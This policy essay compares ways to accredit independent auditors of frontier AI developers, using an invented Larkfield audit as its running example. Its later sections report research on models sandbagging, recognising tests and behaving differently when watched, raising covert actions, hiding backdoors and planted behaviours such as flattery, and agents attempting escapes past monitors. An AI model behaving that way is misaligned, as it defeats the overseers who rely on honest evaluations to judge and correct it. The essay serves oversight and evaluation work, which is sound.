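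The threat of losing a licence should correct this, but Scholl doubts that it would come soon enough or hurt enough. His main example is the credit-rating agencies, which had government recognition when they gave top ratings to bad loans before 2008. He also notes that Hadfield and Clark's design let the private regulator impose its own penalties on a developer, and that Fathom left this out. Without that power, an IVO facing a stubborn client can do little except give up the client's fees.

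Hadfield and Clark anticipated much of this. They discuss the rating agencies and American aviation regulators' failure to supervise Boeing's checks on the 737 MAX, and blame both failures on poor government oversight of the private checkers. They suggest that competitors would help police verifiers, because a verifier that loses a client to a laxer firm has a reason to report that firm. A government would also find it easier to watch five or ten private regulators than 1,000 AI companies.

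That last advantage disappears at the frontier, where there may be fewer than ten developers to watch. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market is hard to sustain when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. If eight developers were split equally among four verifiers, each verifier would have two clients and could lose half its income by angering one of them.

Rare disasters also provide little evidence about which verifiers are careful. A government can count car crashes and see which private regulator's clients have too many. But suppose that each client of a careless AI verifier has a 2% chance of a catastrophic disaster every year, and each client of a careful one has a 0.5% chance. If both verifiers have two clients for five years, the careless one has an 82% chance of seeing no disasters, and the careful one has a 95% chance. Officials would have to judge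 the verifiers' methods directly, which requires much of the technical knowledge that governments lack. Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need in-house experts, though fewer of them.

Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from picking the most lenient ones. Scholl replies that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. This seems too pessimistic, because verifiers could compete for assignments instead of for developers' favour. A government could plant known weaknesses in test systems, see which verifiers found them, and send more assignments to those that did well. This would still reward skill, but the government would in effect be the customer, unlike in the market that Hadfield and Clark describe.

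Fathom has moved partway towards Scholl's position. It now says that participation should be compulsory where the stakes are catastrophic, and that a competitive marketplace suits voluntary checks better than mandatory ones. This concession matters because the case for competition among verifiers is weakest in frontier AI. Yet Fathom also praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing verifiers to check for these same catastrophic risks.

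### One industry-funded body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis proposes giving most of the work to a single American standards body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need highly paid staff and a great deal of computing power.

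The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above thresholds on them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body and federal agencies would test them for dangerous skills in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter and eventually keeping some secret from developers, who might otherwise train their models to pass.

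Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running within months, ideally before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman among those who quickly endorsed the idea.

A single body is attractive because developers could not shop around for an auditor, the few people who know how to test frontier models could work in one place, and every company's model would face the same tests. Hassabis also imagines that it could coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough, which is a power no private auditor has.

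However, the developers would pay for the body and initially decide what it could see. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare this funding to that of the rating agencies. FINRA's defence is a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but Nguyen and colleagues report a worry that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time and shift the board's priorities. They also warn that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every company's unreleased models would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and that some of its findings would be security secrets.

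One proposal would split the work of the single body Hassabis outlined into three parts. Funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Developers would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, which has experience with classified research, could work alongside a civil rights group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology. Developers would commit both money and access for several years in one agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This looks like a clear improvement on Hassabis's outline, although it gives up some of the simplicity that made a single body appealing.

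Hassabis writes that the body could promote an ecosystem of third-party auditors to help with assessments, but he doesn't say who would accredit them or what would happen to a bad one. He also doesn't name the federal agency that would supervise the body. If the body missed a dangerous capability, there might be no second examiner able to notice.

### A public inspector of private auditors

A third group would leave audits to private firms and have a public body inspect those firms. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit America's listed companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation or penalise it in other ways. The government would give final approval to the body's standards, but the body would sit outside the civil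 service so that it could adapt as quickly as a private organisation.

In the invented audit, such an inspector would open Osterby's files some months after the report. It could check why Osterby had picked those 12 test environments, rerun a sample of the 200 staged escapes, and try a few harder ones. If a weak auditor had staged only crude escapes, the inspector would find out before a real agent escaped. The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the threat of revoking a licence after a disaster, which comes too late to catch weak tests beforehand.

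The inspector would need people who could tell a crude escape from a hard one, and AI companies and auditors also want to hire those people. It would also need to see some of the developer's secrets, or at least the auditor's record of them, which would give one more organisation access to confidential information. It would inspect a sample of audits after they were finished, so a developer might have replaced the model by the time the inspector found fault with the audit.

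Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. They want the "AI evaluation ecosystem" to set it up, while policymakers create the inspector. If the programme came first, the auditors would have a large part in writing the terms on which the inspector later judged them. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that might apply for accreditation, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. This overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is a good reason to insist on the government's final approval.

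### The existing accreditation chain

Accreditation bodies already check certifiers in industries from food to information security, under standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, must meet ISO/IEC 17011, which covers how it assesses and monitors certifiers, including by watching them carry out audits. National bodies also evaluate one another, so that a buyer in one country can rely on a certificate from another.

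The standard for a certifier depends on what it certifies. ISO/IEC 17065 covers certifiers of products, processes and services, while ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers of management systems, which are an organisation's policies, responsibilities and routines for handling a subject such as quality or security. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, builds on 17021-1 for firms that certify AI management systems. It specifies what their auditors must know about AI and how to determine the length of an audit. A certifier may not consult on a management system that it certifies, so an accredited Osterby could not have certified a system that it had helped Larkfield design.

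The AI management system itself has to meet ISO/IEC 42001. A company with this certificate has set an AI policy, assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and possible effects of its AI systems, and arranged internal audits and management reviews. It has also defined which parts of its work the certificate covers, which readers should check first. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate from Schellman.

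An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a model is safe. The standard sets no limit on a model's ability to help with a cyberattack and no minimum score for monitoring agents. Each company chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two developers with the same certificate could have very different models and tolerate very different dangers. Larkfield could probably keep its certificate despite its weak monitoring, as long as it had a working process for finding and correcting such failures.

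ISO/IEC 17065 looks more promising because it covers products. But a certifier would still need a standard defining what a safe frontier model must do, and an accreditation body cannot make up for a missing standard by checking the certifier more carefully. Nguyen and colleagues think the science of measurement is too immature for confident verdicts on individual models. They would certify processes and continuous monitoring first, and label early evaluations as provisional. This supports keeping the ISO chain as a base and adding direct tests of the model and its safeguards.

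### Britain's roadmap

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. "Assurance" is the department's term for both checking AI systems and communicating the results.

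The department chose to begin with individual professionals. Accrediting firms or certifying methods depends more on settled technical standards, and AI assurance has few of these. The department planned to convene a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information that assurance providers need from the companies they check. Certification or registration of professionals could follow. The department also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques.

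Britain's order of work has a practical advantage, because a government can describe the skills of a good tester before anyone agrees on the perfect test. It leaves some of the insurer's questions about Osterby open, though. A professional certificate could show that Osterby's staff know how to stage a difficult escape, but not whether Osterby depends on Larkfield for most of its income or whether its managers gave the staff enough time. The roadmap also covers the whole AI assurance market, of which frontier models are a small and unusual part.

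### The EU's external evaluators

The European Union has gone further in requiring outside evaluation, but it leaves more of the choice to developers. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The safety chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to their own tests.

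Under the Code, an external evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if it needs to see them. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

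The developer decides whether an evaluator is qualified, and the European Commission's AI Office can question the decision afterwards. The Code sets up no register or licence for evaluators. A strict developer could use this freedom to hire a small group with rare expertise, but a less careful one could set terms that no good evaluator would accept and then report that its search had failed.

The AI Act separately allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, either to check compliance or to investigate a serious risk. These experts must have relevant technical expertise, be independent of AI providers, and be able to work carefully and objectively. Their appointment qualifies them only for a particular case, so they cannot present it to other clients as a general accreditation.

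### Positions of the companies and trade groups

The leading developers all say they want independent checks, but they differ on how much control the government should have. Anthropic has called for qualified evaluators supported by standards, licensing and pooled funding, with safeguards against companies shopping for lenient ones. According to Fathom, Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model if its assessment shows unacceptable risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to stop a release from the first day.

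OpenAI's June blueprint was more modest. Fathom describes it as letting developers hire their own auditor, with a federal centre setting only the audit method and the government in an advisory role. Fathom considers this the weakest of the proposals it compares, though it has spent two years promoting a rival design. OpenAI's arrangement could start sooner because nobody would have to wait for a licensing office. But it would also let developers choose their auditors, and Scholl expects the trouble to begin with that choice.

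Companies can support bills that differ from their own proposals. Anthropic backed the Illinois bill even though the bill allows any auditor, perhaps because it saw the bill as a useful start.

Trade associations have been more sceptical, complaining that AI auditing is immature. A good accreditation scheme would address part of that complaint. But the California Chamber of Commerce also opposed the standards commission once planned for SB 813, so it objected to more than the lack of standards.

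### Small auditors and academics

Licensing could also drive out some of the people it is meant to recognise. A university group of four might know more about biological risks than any large firm but be unable to afford secure premises, lawyers and a plan that covers every catastrophic risk. Hadfield and Clark expect that, to compete, nonprofit evaluators would have to attract much larger donations or become companies and look for investors. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models a regulatory market mathematically, does not settle whether former AI developers would found new verifiers or existing institutions would divide the market among themselves.

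The largest accounting and certification firms would have an advantage in getting accredited because they already know how to fill in applications and document procedures. If the authority gave too much weight to these skills, it could accredit auditors who keep excellent records but run unimaginative tests.

Brundage and colleagues offer several remedies. Accrediting auditors by speciality would let the university group qualify for biological risk alone. The group could also join a consortium or work as a subcontractor to a larger auditor. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice, which would help people who test models without a contract. A government could also require a licence only for audits with legal consequences and leave other research open to anyone, much as SB 813 lets auditors work without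 a designation.

Subcontracting is probably the easiest of these to arrange, and the FRONTIER Act already provides for it. But the university group would then depend on the large auditor for its next assignment, and the large auditor would decide whether an awkward finding went into the report. An accrediting authority could reduce this problem by requiring auditors to keep each subcontractor's original findings on file so that an inspector could compare them with the published report.

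## What an audit examines and how much confidence it can give

An audit of a frontier developer, and so an auditor's accreditation, can cover any of three things:

- compliance, meaning whether the developer follows its own safety framework;
- adequacy, meaning whether the framework, as the developer applies it, is good enough to control the risks;
- the properties of a particular model, meaning what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work.

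Compliance is probably the easiest to audit because the developer has already written the rules, although vague promises are hard to check. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) suggest that an auditor could turn the framework into a list of specific controls and check each one, or into a set of processes and rate how mature each is. They expect employees who know a review is coming to follow the framework more carefully. Some employees may also tell an outsider about problems they have not reported to senior managers, though others may censor themselves.

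A developer can pass a compliance audit and fail an adequacy audit. Suppose Larkfield's framework requires the company to ask 20 engineers, before it releases an agent, whether the agent could do a month of engineering work unsupervised. If more than half say yes, Larkfield must tighten its security. Seven say yes, so Larkfield releases the agent with its existing security. Osterby checks the list of engineers, their answers and the dates, and correctly reports that Larkfield followed its rule. An adequacy audit would examine whether the rule was good enough. The engineers had used the agent for only a few days, and nobody had given it a month-long task. The rule also let Larkfield disregard a warning from about a third of the engineers.

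Anthropic has relied on similar evidence. Its main evidence for a limit on the autonomous capabilities of its model Claude Opus 4.6 was a small survey of its employees, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, puts the number at 16. METR doubted that the survey would reliably catch worrying new capabilities. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR graded its agreement with each claim separately from the quality of the reasoning, so readers can see that it accepted the main conclusion despite significant problems with the analysis.

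### The AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor is in its conclusions. They are not safety grades, so an auditor working at a high level could confidently conclude that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Scope | Evidence | Duration | What the auditor must assume | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
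| **AAL-1: limited** | One AI system and the decisions about it | Tests of several versions of the model, some internal documents, written statements and a few interviews | A few weeks to a few months | The developer's statements are largely true | No glaring problems found; little assurance about the company as a whole |
| **AAL-2: moderate** | One or more systems, plus wider company practices | Partial access to model internals, samples of logs, decision and incident records, interviews across departments | Months at least | The developer is not actively deceiving the auditor, and the samples are representative | Can find negligence and selective reporting; may miss long-running concealment |
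| **AAL-3: high** | Potentially all company activities | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Several years | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Conclusion highly likely to be true; most concealment found |
| **AAL-4: very high** | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Nothing about the developer's honesty; only that the verification methods have no unknown flaws | Can find deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

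The assumptions about honesty matter most to someone relying on the report. An AAL-2 auditor draws its conclusions mainly from direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the developer's tests. A hospital could reasonably expect such an auditor to notice that Larkfield had published only its most favourable results, but not to find a model that Larkfield was deliberately hiding.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, and most outside assessments fall short of it. At the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access to models than ordinary users. The paper counts METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. It recommends that all frontier AI undergo at least an AAL-1 audit and that the most advanced developers move to AAL-2 soon.

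The paper roughly estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. According to the paper, AAL-3 is currently very difficult and AAL-4 is infeasible, but AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Some audits do not fit neatly into one level. Osterby gathered direct evidence about Larkfield's monitoring and searched billing records for missing test environments, as an AAL-2 auditor might, but it examined only one claim. Readers therefore need to know an audit's scope as well as its level.

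An audit with a narrow scope can mislead even when every finding is correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. A developer may control its best-known product well while an internal research model has wider permissions and weaker safeguards. A small change to a filter, or to the tools a model can use, may make a finding outdated. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe when combined. Strong security around a public product gives little protection if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded training system.

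Even at the highest level, an auditor would lack an agreed standard of safety. Brundage and colleagues point out that existing regulations generally require developers to have safety policies but place few substantive requirements on them.

### Why model evaluations limit an opinion

Results from a test may not carry over to real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become more variable as evaluators move from a single model to a system, and then to several interacting agents.

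Evidence from actual use can make an auditor more confident. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been public for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before release does not have this evidence.

A model can have a dangerous capability that an audit fails to find. Suppose Osterby asks a Larkfield model 200 times to write a working cyberattack, and it fails every time. A model that succeeded in 1% of attempts would still have about a 13% chance of failing all 200. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts with that model would almost certainly get at least one working attack.

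This calculation also assumes that Osterby used the best available method, which it may not have. A scaffold is software that organises a model's work and gives it tools. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* reports that one experimental scaffold helped Opus 4.6 achieve a 427-fold speedup on a task where a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of expert work. An auditor that had not tried this scaffold might have seriously underestimated the model.

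Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and treated the score as an approximate upper bound. METR expected extra training to raise the score. But Anthropic then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the capability but slightly more suspicious that other experiments contained mistakes.

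A model might also hide what it can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a small blinded exercise in which evaluators looking for hidden underperformance correctly classified only one of five models at first, and two of five after a second attempt.

### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 746 records of tests and real conversations. A score of 0.5 is equal to guessing, and 1 means the model separated the two kinds perfectly. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.89, which means it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation about 89% of the time.

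The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors in the study. Google's score, for example, rose from 0.76 to 0.87. If the trend continues, auditors will find it harder to disguise their tests from the models that most need testing.

These scores do not measure how often a model notices a test unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. The real conversations also came mostly from public collections, which may differ from a developer's own traffic. Models do sometimes raise the subject themselves, and Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. Counting such remarks gives only a minimum for how often models notice a test, since they may notice without saying so. In its June 2026 account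 of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's rates of evaluation awareness as "significant, and not always verbalized".

A model might behave well because a test appears to be monitored, or badly because the test appears to be a simulation with no real consequences. An auditor therefore cannot correct for this by assuming that real behaviour will always be worse.

The problem has already stopped one outside evaluator from reaching a firm conclusion. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6, but the model often said it was being tested. In a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*, Apollo said it did not believe it could gain much evidence about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Apollo's caution was useful because a less careful evaluator might have presented the results as reassuring.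 METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from its tests.

Researchers disagree about how much evaluations can still establish. According to NPR, Dan Selsam of OpenAI wrote that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. But Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

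An auditor can at least measure evaluation awareness alongside the behaviour it is testing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell tests from real use. A clean result deserves more weight when the model rarely recognises the tests.

### What an accreditor could test

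An accreditor has to judge auditors while these methods remain unsettled, and could begin with their staff. The accreditation programme that Brundage and colleagues propose would include a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, which would screen out some unqualified applicants. But success at breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on the tester's skill, which a written exam would measure poorly. An accreditor could learn more by watching applicants work on an unfamiliar model.

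It could also inspect an auditor's procedures, such as whether the auditor writes down its questions, measures and pass marks before seeing any results, and keeps records that would let someone else repeat the work. If Osterby had done this, Larkfield would have found it harder to argue after the fact that the supplier's environments were out of scope. But Osterby could follow a documented procedure perfectly and still run a poor test.

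To test repeatability, Brundage and colleagues propose checking whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor redo some audits with the same access. Large disagreements would show that at least one auditor was unreliable, but agreement is less informative because both auditors can miss the same fault. If two auditors working independently each miss 65% of hidden faults, both will miss at least 42% of them on average. Shared methods would make them more likely to miss the same faults. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique published on LessWrong, raises a similar concern about Anthropic's automated evaluators, which came largely from the same family as the model under test.

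Planted faults avoid this problem because the accreditor knows the right answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or having a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%.

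The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and received the weaker of two kinds of training not to confess. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger kind. An accreditor could therefore make the same auditor look excellent or poor by choosing different faults.

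A single overall score could also hide important differences. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, it identified deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Some tools that produced good evidence on their own did not help the investigator, which underused them or could not separate useful clues from noise. An accreditor should therefore give little weight to an auditor's list of tools and observe what the auditor can do with them.

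The investigator was an AI model, so its success rates do not show how well a human audit firm would do. Every model in the set also had a planted behaviour, so an accreditor would need to include clean models to measure how often an auditor raises false alarms. It would also need many models, because if Osterby found 14 faults out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The accreditor would have to keep making new faults, since auditors would soon learn to look for the old ones.

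This approach would work better for compliance audits than for adequacy audits. For a compliance audit, an accreditor could create records for a fictional developer, leave a test environment off the official list, and see whether the applicant noticed. For an adequacy audit, it could plant an obvious weakness, such as Larkfield's staff survey, but experts would disagree about many harder cases. Until there are standards for what a safety framework must achieve, accreditation for adequacy audits would rest largely on experts' opinions of the auditor's reasoning, which are weaker evidence than a record of finding known faults.

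## What auditors are allowed to see and publish

Even an auditor that finds every planted fault in an accreditor's exercise is limited by what a developer lets it see and what it may publish. In 2026, developers and evaluators set both limits by private contract, and the terms varied widely, even among evaluators of the same developer.

An evaluator with black-box access can send a model requests and read the answers, but cannot see how the model produces them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024), to which Apollo Research contributed, argues against relying on this kind of access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026), also co-authored by Casper, develops the argument. It found that outside evaluators still often received only black-box access, little technical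 information, and days rather than weeks to do the work.

### What each kind of access can check

**Querying the released model.** With an ordinary account, an evaluator can check whether the product refuses dangerous requests when its safeguards are on. Tests of an earlier version cannot settle this, because the developer may have changed the safeguards since. Outsiders cannot always test the final version before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked the serious cyberattack prompts they had verified, but the institute could not check this itself.

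Queries are a poor way to find behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a particular three-word sequence drawn from 10,000 common words. There are a trillion possible sequences, so an evaluator testing a million a day would need about 2,700 years to try them all. Charnock and colleagues, drawing on the 2024 paper, report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting such hidden triggers, which researchers call backdoors.

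**Versions without safeguards, and visible reasoning.** Suppose Larkfield claims its new agent cannot write a working cyberattack. If the public version refuses 200 requests, Osterby learns that the safeguards work but not what the agent could do without them. To check the claim, Osterby needs a version without the safety training and filters. The raw chain of thought, which is the working a model writes out before it answers, also helps because it can show whether the model tried and failed or decided not to try. OpenAI gave METR both kinds of access for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied raw chains of thought for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

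**Weights, internals and fine-tuning.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations are its internal states while it produces an answer. An evaluator with access only to a model's ordinary answers cannot rule out that the model behaves well only because it recognised a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 in which researchers edited the model's reasoning, which an ordinary account does not allow. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

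Auditors also need to see more than the chain of thought. Anthropic found signs that its model Mythos Preview recognised a test in 6.5% of cases when it examined the model's activations, and in 0.8% when it examined the written reasoning. Apollo earns its income from evaluations that need deeper access, so it has an interest in arguing for that access, but Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion.

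Fine-tuning, a short course of extra training, lets an evaluator check whether safety training removed a dangerous skill or only hid it. If a little of this training brings the skill back, the model still had it. Access to the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word makes rare behaviour easier to measure. Thousands of queries can miss an answer that a model gives once in 100,000 attempts, but an evaluator who could see the probabilities might estimate that rate from a handful of queries, at least for a short answer.

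**Training data, checkpoints and logs.** Training records, checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in its training) and logs of internal use can help auditors check claims about the past, such as that training never rewarded a model for evading its controls, or that agents inside the company have never tried to evade theirs. Testing the finished model cannot establish either claim. Apollo Research argued in September that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

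An auditor needs **documents and private staff interviews** to check claims about how a company made a decision. In the Larkfield example, the survey records would show that seven of the 20 engineers thought the agent could work unsupervised for a month, but not that three others had changed their answers after talking to a manager. Those three might not mention it with the manager in the room. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) used unredacted internal materials, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

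Giving auditors more of one kind of access does not make up for too little of another. Charnock and colleagues note that a backdoor remains very hard to find through queries, even for an evaluator who has the full training data. They propose matching access to how much a release changes the model. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities would call for white-box access, which lets evaluators inspect and alter the model's internals.

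Apollo prefers a parity rule, under which outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. This is easier to enforce than a general duty to give "appropriate" access, the word used in the EU's Code of Practice. But a developer that did little internal testing would owe outsiders little access, so parity works better alongside a fixed minimum than in place of one.

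### The September pledges and Anthropic's three tiers

In June 2026 METR still needed OpenAI's approval for what it published about OpenAI's models. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol with a warning that it had worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text. The warning let readers take the restriction into account, but they could not know what METR might have written without the restriction.

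In September, after the agent incidents, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed bringing outside evaluators inside AI companies. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

The negotiations that followed were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. One person familiar with such dealings told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks, which leads to disputes over redactions. Another said Anthropic had recently become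 more open.

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October. It plans three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
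3. Evaluators in the top tier have similar publication rights and access like an employee's. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. The METR staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information.

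These terms are close to what Amodei proposed, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* presents the agreement as carrying out the idea in his essay. But excluding architecture could become a serious gap. Evaluators depend heavily on reading what models write as they reason, and a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning in internal states that are hard to read. METR might see the effects in its tests, but it could not examine the design that caused them.

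The right to challenge a redaction also has limits. If METR said that Anthropic had removed something important and Anthropic disagreed, readers would know about the dispute but could not settle it. Some of METR's earlier reports already addressed what companies had withheld. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) was less reassuring. METR noted that the Anthropic report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

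### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had already tried an embedded arrangement between 21 July and 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test its system for monitoring agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. The researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices it lent them stayed there. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

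On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, each with its own scope:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their controls, whether strong tests provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring.
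- **Transluce** will examine whether OpenAI's safety evaluations after training are good enough. In 2027 it plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
- **Goodfire** will help OpenAI's researchers find and correct problems during training.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the main readers of Goodfire's work are OpenAI staff.

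Apollo published the most detailed terms. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), Apollo can examine training code and data, records of some training processes and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which employees Apollo may speak to.

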